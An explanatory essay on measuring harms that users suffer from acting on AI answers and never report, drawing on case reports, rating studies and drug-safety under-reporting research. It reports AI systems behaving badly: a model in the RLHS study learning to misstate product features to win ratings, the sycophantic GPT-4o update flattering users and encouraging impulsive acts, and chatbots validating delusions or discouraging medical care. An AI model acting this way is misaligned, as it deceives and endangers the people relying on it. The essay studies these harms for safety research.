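# Measuring harms from AI answers that users act on and never report

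## What is a silent harm, and why does it leave no trace?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about their health, money, legal position and relationships, and many of them act on the answers. Some answers are wrong, and others are right in general but wrong for the person asking. A silent harm is one that someone suffers by acting on an AI answer and that produces no complaint, rating or report linked to that answer. Because there are no complaints to count, researchers have to estimate how common silent harms are from other evidence.

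One well-documented case was almost silent. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first mentioned no medicines or supplements. Blood tests showed an unusually high chloride level, which can happen when a laboratory instrument misreads bromide as chloride. With help from the poison control service, the doctors concluded that the most likely cause was bromism, which is poisoning by bromide salts. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He did not explain what he had done until he was recovering. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride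 out of his diet. For three months he had used sodium bromide from the internet instead, after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3.

The doctors found the poisoning through lab tests, and they learned of the chatbot because the patient happened to mention it. They had no access to his conversation log, so they never saw the answer he got and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they put the question to ChatGPT 3.5 themselves, the answer also named bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. That makes the man's account more believable. But responses vary and depend on what the user typed before, so the test can't show whether his own answer carried a warning that he passed over.

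### From an answer to a report

A good deal has to happen before anyone else hears of a harm like this. A user asks a question, and the answer is wrong or unsuitable. The user acts on it and comes to harm. The user then has to recognise the harm, trace it to the answer, and tell someone who keeps a record. The expected number of reports is the number of questions multiplied by the probability of each later step, given that all the earlier steps have happened:

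Expected reports = N × p(wrong) × p(act) × p(harm) × p(notice) × p(attribute) × p(report)

- N is the exposure: how many questions of a certain kind people ask in a certain period, for instance questions about dizziness that people put to one chatbot in a month.
- p(wrong) is the share of those questions that get a wrong or unsuitable answer.
- p(act) is the share of users with such an answer who act on it. Staying at home because the answer was reassuring counts as acting.
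- p(harm) is the share of those who act who then suffer a loss or injury that they would otherwise have escaped.
- p(notice) is the share of the people harmed who recognise that something bad has happened to them.
- p(attribute) is the share of those who notice who connect the harm with the answer.
- p(report) is the share of those who make the connection who tell somebody who keeps a record.

The terms up to and including p(harm) multiply to give the number of harms. The last three probabilities multiply to give the fraction of harms that anyone reports, and one minus that fraction is the under-reporting rate. A count of complaints measures only the product of all the terms, so ten complaints could come from a dozen harms among people who complain readily or from many thousands among people who hardly ever do. Complaints could also double after a newspaper story about chatbots because readers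 learned that a chatbot might be to blame, even if the answers were no worse than before.

Epidemiologists have long worked with chains like this. In *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, Hall, Yohannes and colleagues (2008) estimated how many Australians catch these gut infections. The authorities hear of a case only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders a stool test, the laboratory finds the bacterium and the laboratory reports the result. In the telephone survey behind the estimate, 374 people had recently had diarrhoea. Of these, 75 had seen a doctor, and 15 had a test ordered. Hall and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of the four steps for salmonella and estimated about 695 cases in the community for every 100 that reached the authorities (95% interval 399 to 1,643). *Foodborne Illness Acquired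 in the United States*, which covers illnesses in 2019, still corrects its counts for cases missed in the same ways.

The Australian figures suggest that a single multiplier won't work for AI harms. About one in two cases reached the authorities when the illness was long and bloody, compared with about one in 150 when it was short and mild. Reports therefore over-represent the worst cases, and the correction has to differ by severity. Salmonella is also easier to measure than AI harms, because laboratories detect the bacterium in stool samples about 98% of the time, while no test shows that a late diagnosis began with a chatbot.

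### Four kinds of silence

Sociologists of law faced the same problem in asking why so few injuries end in court. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path to a dispute into naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). They argued that most injuries drop out early, before any institution could know of them. The three steps correspond closely to the last three probabilities in the formula. A person harmed by an AI answer may also reach the claiming step and have nowhere to take the claim.

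The quietest harm is one that the injured person never notices. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a housing benefit, is wrongly told no, and doesn't apply, no letter will tell her what she lost. Felstiner and colleagues use the example of people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and don't know it. They also point out that researchers who ask shipyard workers about their breathing, to find out who has asbestosis without realising it, are likely to change what the workers perceive. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by using documents. For example, they can identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whatever the buyers think.

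*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Those users may still have noticed the failure. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to object, and among the longer ones the share of failures that were invisible was 50%. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same questions. Most of their failures were also invisible, but that test had no live user who could have objected.

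In other cases the person knows about the harm but never connects it with the answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly reassures a user that some symptoms are benign. When the user later gets a delayed diagnosis, they may not think back to that exchange, because they can blame the disease itself or many other things.

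Some users know what went wrong but tell nobody who could record it. A man takes a chatbot's advice to confront his sister by text message, she stops speaking to him, and he complains about the advice to a friend but not to the provider. *Feedback by Design* (2026), an interview study of chatbot users, found something similar with more ordinary dissatisfaction. Inexperienced users commonly just abandoned a conversation that had gone badly, and several had not known that they could give feedback.

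Finally, there may be no channel for reporting the harm. A tenant runs a freely downloadable model on her own laptop, asks it how long she has to appeal an eviction, and misses the deadline because the answer is wrong. She knows which answer misled her, but no company received the conversation, and the court's file will show only a late appeal. In the formula, p(report) is then zero, so the expected number of reports is zero however many tenants make the same mistake. To the person harmed, this may feel much like not knowing that a feedback button exists, but a provider can tell its users about a button, whereas somebody has to build a missing channel.

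### Potential harm, realised harm and omissions

Researchers have so far mostly measured the early steps in the chain from answer to harm. The harm potential of an answer is the chance that it would hurt someone who acted on it, whether or not anyone did. Realised harm is a loss or injury that happened because someone acted on an answer. If the user only wanted a limerick, a failed answer of the kind Potts and Sudhof counted may have no harm potential.

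Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the potential harm of AI medical advice. They took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, asked board-certified physicians to rate thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and scored AI recommendations against those ratings. In the results, including tests from May and June 2026, individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. The systems' error rates measure dangerous advice in a test that affected no patient's care. The questions also came from doctors and included details from the medical record, so the rates can't be assumed to apply to a layperson who types a few lines.

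Estimating realised harm from harm potential requires the exposure and p(act), the probability that a user acts on the answer, and p(act) matters a good deal. In a randomised study within the same project, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI help. The help improved their plans, yet they often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them. If trained readers take only part of an answer, ordinary users probably do too, so they avoid some bad advice but also miss some good advice. The people who act on a strange answer are probably not typical users either. The man with bromism, for example, had studied nutrition at college and saw his diet as a personal experiment.

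More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, or failures to recommend something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of six models, also found omission to be the larger problem. The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for harm by omission, but were no higher than 0.61 for harm by commission, which means recommending something harmful. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain because a version of Claude Opus did the grading and an Opus model was among the six. Omissions are also the more common error in human medicine. *Sins of omission* (Hayward, Asch, Hogan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the records of more than 600 patients in a US Veterans Affairs health system and found nearly 3,000 errors, the large majority of them care that patients should have had and didn't get.

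Omissions are harder to see than acts, which usually leave evidence. The bromide was in the man's blood, and a seller had presumably taken his order. But a doctor's visit that never took place produces no chart entry, and a benefits office has no file on a person who never applied. An observer can spot the omission only by comparing what happened with what should have happened. The consequences also look natural, as when an untreated illness gets worse.

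The omissions that do surface tend to be dramatic. In July 2026 a former pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). According to the complaint, as reported by Quartz (2026), the chatbot told him to rest at home in a recliner and said that only another eight to ten episodes would justify professional attention. FindLaw adds that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the clot on his immobility. These are allegations, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. But the claim exists only because the outcome was nearly fatal, a doctor allegedly made the link, and the conversation survived for the complaint to quote. If his illness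 had been milder, the same weeks of delay might well have seemed like bad luck.

### The missing records

DeVerna and colleagues argue that this invisibility is built into the way people now get health guidance. When a clinician advises a patient, the advice is entered in a chart. When a drug hurts someone, an adverse-event report goes into a public record, where enough reports can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have seen. A misleading advertisement is public, so a regulator can act on it. A chatbot's answer rarely leaves a comparable record. Only the company that runs the chatbot can see the exchange, or only the user if the model runs on the user's own machine. And because the answer is fluent and confident, the reader sees no sign of an error and has no reason to complain. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that no record exists outside the platform and that users have no channel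 for reporting harm.

Silent harms can leave some trace. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old woman who had come to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. They reviewed her chat logs and could quote the chatbot telling her that she wasn't crazy. Evidence can therefore reach people outside the platform when the user has kept the logs and a doctor looks at them. People can also report harms to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, which lists the bromide case. But that still depends on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to the AI's answer and writing in.

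Providers hold logs, but DeVerna and colleagues complain that outsiders can't access them. Even with access, outsiders would find only the question and the answer, and nothing about what followed unless the user came back and talked about it. A hospital's record can show the harm without the AI answer that preceded it. In the bromide case, the chart recorded a poisoning and a psychosis, OpenAI may have had the answer, and the patient was the only link between them.

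Medical records also miss anyone who never seeks care. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* separates infections in people who never see a professional from infections that a professional sees but the surveillance system fails to capture. Harms from AI answers are missed in both ways, and even a patient who reaches a hospital may not mention a chatbot unless someone asks. Still, a record lets somebody go back and look when nobody has complained. Hayward and colleagues could find thousands of omissions because they had charts to review. AI answers lack this kind of paper trail, which is why DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right of access to their own health conversations, so that a patient can at least show one to a doctor.

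Even a complete log may leave the cause of a harm uncertain. The woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated had barely slept and was taking a prescription stimulant when she first fell ill. Her doctors concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had helped her delusions form. She had a second episode three months later, when she was again short of sleep and back on the stimulant, but this one arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

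## Do users notice bad answers, and do their ratings show it?

Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A provider looking for harmful answers would naturally start with these ratings because they are so easy to collect. A rating records what the user thought when clicking, usually just after reading the answer and before acting on it. A man who asks whether his chest pain can wait until Monday can immediately judge whether the reply is clear, plausible and what he was hoping to hear, but he can't yet know whether waiting is safe.

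Ratings also tend to capture the less dangerous mistakes, because users mostly believe the errors that hurt them. A user who spots an error and clicks thumbs-down probably won't act on the answer, so that error does little damage.

*RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model that is weak by current standards, advised customers in a simulated marketplace. When the model learned from ratings given before the outcome was known, satisfaction ratings rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. The model learned to say that products met customers' requirements when they didn't, for example by claiming 8K resolution for a product that lacked it. When the ratings came after a simulated outcome instead, the benefit to customers rose throughout training, and the model told customers what the products couldn't do.

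### Few users rate, and they aren't typical

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs, from March to May 2025, from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Their random sample of 372 developers, who had each made more than ten requests, had about 6,300 conversations containing about 36,000 turns. The developers rated about 200 of those turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Other products also have low rates, such as a dislike rate of 0.16% at the Chinese company Tencent. If 1,000 people got the same wrong answer about a drug interaction and rated it as often as Google's developers rated theirs, the provider would receive about six ratings, some of which might be thumbs-up.

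A small sample can still be informative if it's random, but people rate when they feel strongly. The share of ratings that are positive depends on three quantities:

Thumbs-up share = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × d)

If 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up, the share of answers that satisfied the user depends on who leaves ratings. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, the share is 80%. If dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to rate as satisfied users, it is about 98%. If satisfied users are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, it is 67%. The ratings alone can't show which of these is right.

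Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, mention a deployed system where 34% of answers were good based on user ratings, while the corrected estimate was 83%. The example comes from their own earlier filing, but the gap is believable. To produce it, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. They also ran a test that others can repeat, using a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4 and simulating users who rated only a few of them. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction came within 4 to 13 points, but only when they gave it some outside knowledge of how readily users click each button. Without that knowledge, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points.

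Even a perfect correction for missing ratings would not solve the larger problem that users can be satisfied with answers that later harm them. Morandi and Viswanathan define a good answer as one that a person would rate as satisfactory, so their method estimates how many users would have been satisfied if all of them had rated. It would count an answer as good if it pleased a user but cost her money a month later.

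### How many errors do people catch?

People miss many errors even in studies that invite them to criticise the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI responses and checked whether participants named them when asking for changes. Participants named the error in 38% of the faulty responses. They said they had noticed the specific problem in 50% and had at least suspected that something was wrong in 73%, so some people apparently noticed an error and didn't mention it. In a group where the assistant had begun by asking a clarifying question, the figures were 30%, 40% and 63%, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants in that group were less likely to report errors close to what the assistant had asked about (23%) than errors elsewhere (37%). Perhaps a sensible question reassured them that the assistant had understood that part.

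Outside an experiment, nobody plants the errors, so researchers have to check the facts themselves. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a small check of 50 responses. Twelve made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes. One user caught the model inventing things, but that user was an expert on Italian comics who had set out to test it.

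Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement don't have that kind of expertise. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to act on them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but there's little reason to think lay readers have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

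The people who miss errors may also be those who rely on chatbots most. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to end up with the right answer. Trust helped when the chatbot was right. A provider that hears mainly from sceptical users will therefore learn less about the users most exposed to its mistakes.

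### Do people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps being wrong?

Missing one error might not matter much if people gradually learned which assistants to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do learn this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

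In the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students did the same without learning the answers. The last question in both was one the student felt unsure about. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students either to learn the answers or not. About half of them had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint. Its last question was one the student had got right and felt very sure about, so the advisor always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who adopted the advisor's answer at the end of the fifth conversation.

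| Experiment | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students learned the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students did not | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students learned the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: students did not | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who learned the answers grew warier of an advisor that had misled them, though most still followed it in Experiment 1. Students who didn't learn the answers followed a consistently wrong advisor about as often as a consistently right one. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance.

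The students also rated the advisor afterwards, and their ratings distinguished good advisors from bad ones somewhat better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, students without the answers rated how often the advisor had been wrong on a seven-point scale. They gave the always-right advisor 3.0, and gave 4.0 to both the advisor that was right half the time and the one that was always wrong. In Experiment 1, where the answers were available, the three scores were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. Ratings from people who never learn the right answers may therefore give some sign that an advisor is unreliable, without showing how unreliable it is. In Experiment 3, this question didn't provide even that sign, although students without the answers did rate the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive.

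Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an AI advisor started high and fell when they saw evidence of mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out cautious and relax only once the assistant had proved itself. In Experiment 4, with 386 adults recruited online, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. When people disagreed with the advisor in the first conversation, they adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 50% of the time.

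These experiments probably exaggerate how easily a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. The advisor was trying to persuade, whereas a chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may back down when a user objects. The students had no financial reason to be right, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. But many real users are in much the same position as the group without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear and have many other causes, and that some personal questions never get a definite answer.

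### Highly rated conversations that could do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings with the content of their conversations. It used 563,612 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. An automated classifier scored each interaction for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The team also ran the classifier on 1.5 million ordinary conversations to estimate how common this potential is. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the research, a user with common symptoms fears a rare disease. If Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, the potential to distort beliefs is severe. Writing a complete message for the user to send to a partner counts as having potential to distort actions.

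For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The pattern was similar across topics.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the text that a distortion had occurred. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it where their value judgements had been distorted or where they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. The low share for regretted actions is partly due to the classifier, which counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret and connected it with the AI. Those users had already found out that something had gone wrong and returned to the same conversation to say so.

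In the terms that Felstiner and colleagues used for disputes, a user who writes that she should never have sent the message has named an injury and blamed the chatbot for it. Clicking thumbs-down takes her little extra effort. A user who comes to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that his neighbours are spying on him hasn't named any injury, and he may feel grateful. A thumbs-up from him would record the harm as a success. A provider that ranked types of conversation by their share of thumbs-down would therefore put the regretted messages near the top of its list of problems and the false beliefs near the bottom. It couldn't correct for this by multiplying the complaints by some factor, as epidemiologists do with reported infections, because people with false beliefs add to the thumbs-up count.

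Ratings can also mislead about trends. The share of thumbs-up ratings in the Claude data rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, but the proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose over roughly the same period. Someone who watched only the approval rate would have thought the product was improving, and it may have been improving at most things. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, which would leave other kinds of conversation with a larger share of the sample. They don't attribute the rise in distortion potential to any single cause.

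They also list several reasons for caution about the ratings. The raters chose to rate, so they may differ from other users, and their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so it may not reflect the worrying part. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier makes mistakes, and potential for distortion is only potential harm, which most of these users may have escaped. Some people may like handing over a decision and wouldn't necessarily be worse off for it. Still, the ratings were higher, and one would expect lower ratings if users generally found these conversations unpleasant.

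### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings can also mislead a company about a whole model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

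OpenAI used user ratings at two stages. During training, it rewarded the model for answers that scored well on several signals, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before release, it ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' impressions.

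The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, had combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the shift worse. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied heavily on the same kind of judgement. If a model has learned to give answers that people like on first reading, asking people whether they like them won't reveal the fault. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems of this kind even when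 the A/B tests look good.

### What a thumbs-down is good for

In the same account, OpenAI calls the ratings a useful signal and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Two studies support this. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people type into the conversation, such as a correction or a reworded request, and checked whether negative feedback might just be annoyance at refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere, so users were mostly objecting to poor answers. Nam and colleagues found that developers' ratings tended to agree with the tone of their next message, although only 32 turns had both a rating and a clearly positive or negative tone.

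Users can also know things a model can't work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. It dealt with 81.7% of the errors unaided and 90.9% when given a short complaint like one a user might write. A bare thumbs-down contains less information than a written complaint, so it would probably help less.

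A thumbs-up is weaker evidence than a thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues found that some users who praised the model were thanking it for going along with an improper request. According to Nam and colleagues, developers may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. Providers therefore have good reason to read conversations that users mark down, but a thumbs-up is a much weaker reason to skip one. OpenAI was, after all, watching user feedback among other signals in the weekend before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

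## Which harms do complaints and incident reports miss?

A complaint takes more effort than a thumbs-down, but people can make one later, when they may know how things turned out. Drug regulators have relied on such reports for decades. They wait for doctors and patients to report suspected side effects of medicines already on sale, which is called passive monitoring. In active surveillance, researchers look for cases in a defined group of people, for example by questioning every patient who takes a certain drug. Comparing the two gives an estimate of how much passive monitoring misses.

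Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that researchers found by intensive searching had never reached the reporting system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In general practice, doctors and patients left 80% of serious reactions unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

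Even an obvious drug reaction may go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually a reaction to a drug, the skin peels away as if burned, and many patends are treated in burn centres. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, found that Canada's monitoring programme received 25 reports of the condition between 1995 and 2000. Over the same period, burn centres admitted 250 patients with it, and the estimate from hospital discharge records was about 674. The programme therefore received reports of 10% of cases by the first count and 4% by the second. The 4% is less certain because the discharge records used one code for several skin conditions, so Mittmann and colleagues had to estimate what share of those patients had toxic epidermal necrolysis.

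*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report. The most common reason, found in ten studies, was that patients didn't recognise the reaction, or didn't know that they could report it or how. In six studies, patients assumed that any drug on the market must be safe, and in six they found reporting too much work or kept putting it off. Some thought reporting was the doctor's job. Others had stopped taking the drug, or had seen nothing come of an earlier report.

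### From medicines to chatbots

Most of these reasons should apply to AI answers too. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of the websites that collect reports of chatbot harm. When he wrote in April 2026, there was also no legal duty to report such harm comparable to the duty for medicines.

The 94% figure doesn't carry over to chatbots. A prescribed drug reaches the patient through a doctor and a pharmacist, who know what the patient is taking and may suspect the drug when something goes wrong. Nobody is in that position when someone asks a chatbot whether he can stop his blood thinner. Reports about a drug also concern the same product, while a hundred complaints about ChatGPT might concern a hundred different answers from several models. A chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the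 question and on the earlier conversation, and the provider may replace the model within months.

Prescriptions also leave a record of exposure. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) could divide each year's reports by the number of patients who had filled a prescription. Researchers outside the AI companies rarely know how many people asked a chatbot about blood thinners, let alone how many followed the answer. The one advantage of a chatbot is that its log may preserve the advice word for word. People probably report an even smaller share of harms from AI answers than of drug reactions, but nobody has measured this.

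### Which way each bias pulls

People are much more likely to report some harms than others, so reports don't reliably show which kinds of harm are common or how many harms there are in total. If people reported a random 6% of harms, the reports would accurately show which kinds are common, and multiplying their number by about 17 would give the total.

Severe harms are usually over-represented in complaints and incident reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022), a study by employees of the drugs' manufacturer, compared unprompted reports with what patients said in follow-up phone calls. For a glaucoma drop, the calls found 94 reactions, all mild, among 246 patients. Of the 75 reactions reported unprompted, 18 were moderate or severe. Per daily dose, the calls found more than 16,000 times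 as many reactions as the unprompted reports did. That ratio shouldn't be taken too literally, because it compares doses that patients used in Peru with doses that the company sold in 13 countries, and most of the reactions found in the calls were eye irritation. But it suggests that people hardly ever report a mild reaction that they were expecting.

New kinds of harm are also over-represented. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022), doctors are most likely to report a serious and previously unknown reaction to a new drug, and one of their main reasons for not reporting a reaction is that it is already well known. Similarly, a medical journal published the first case of bromide poisoning linked to a chatbot, but journals probably wouldn't publish the fiftieth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI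 systems, warns that individual failures may also get less news coverage as AI becomes routine. The count for a familiar harm could then fall even though the harm continued.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, which tends to be when its use is growing. Reported incidents would then rise with usage even if AI were causing no more harm. Because media attention raises the count and familiarity lowers it, we can't tell from the count alone which effect is larger.

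Complaints and incident reports are more likely to capture harms that are visibly linked to AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. With chatbots, harm from a message that encourages suicide is much easier to attribute than harm from an answer that fails to mention that a symptom needs a doctor. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI medical advice, so complaints and incident reports probably miss a large part of the problem.

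People with more education also reported more drug reactions in the three studies Costa and colleagues found that linked education to reporting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. Complaints and incident reports are therefore likely to under-count harms to people who have little schooling or who use a chatbot in a language such as Albanian or Tamil. Some of these users may also be less able to check an answer, which would make the gap worse.

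A long delay between answer and harm makes a report less likely. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a painkiller, they may be ill by evening and still have the conversation open. If its advice persuades a 30-year-old not to join an employer's pension scheme, the loss may become obvious only 35 years later. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 AI incidents involving children and makes the related point that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, seldom produce a single event that anyone could report.

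These biases multiply. If one kind of case is twice as likely as another to be noticed, twice as likely to be traced to the AI and twice as likely to interest a journalist, it is eight times as likely to end up in a database.

### Reports can rise while harm falls

Suppose that a chatbot receives ten million questions about medicines every year. The figures in this table are invented.

| Year | People harmed | Share who report it | Reports |
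|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.5% | 15 |

After the first year, the provider improves the model and the number of people harmed halves. Users also learn from a widely covered lawsuit that a chatbot might be to blame, so more of them report. In the third year, the lawsuit is no longer in the news, and a faulty update triples the harm. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the second year was the worst and the third the safest, when the reverse is true.

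A jump like the second year's has happened in drug safety. Dubrall and colleagues found that reports of drug reactions in Germany rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with prescriptions in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, while reports of serious reactions stayed at about 3 per 10,000. The most likely explanation is a European rule that took full effect in November 2017 and required drug companies to pass on reports of non-serious reactions too. Most of the new reports came from consumers and described non-serious reactions, so the usual bias towards severe cases can weaken or reverse when the rules for collecting reports change. The steady rate of serious reports doesn't prove that serious harm was steady, but German medicines are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in a year.

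### Databases built from news

Two of the best-known public collections of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, depend mainly on journalists.

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes a collection of incidents notorious enough to appear in the popular or research press. A research assistant assembled the first batch by starting from links that two researchers had gathered, searching Google for related keywords and reading the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now submit a report, but one editor, Daniel Atherton, does much of the work. The database credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

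The count therefore depends heavily on what the editors have time to look for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 108 new incidents for November 2025 to January 2026. The roundup for February to April has 109, and the one for May to July has 148. Many of the 148 came from older news stories and a backlog of incidents, so the increase of more than a third may not reflect an equal rise in harm that quarter. Some of the 109 came from Atherton's searches of Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. AI may well have caused more harm in that period, since many more people were using it, but more coverage and more editing could also have raised the count, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

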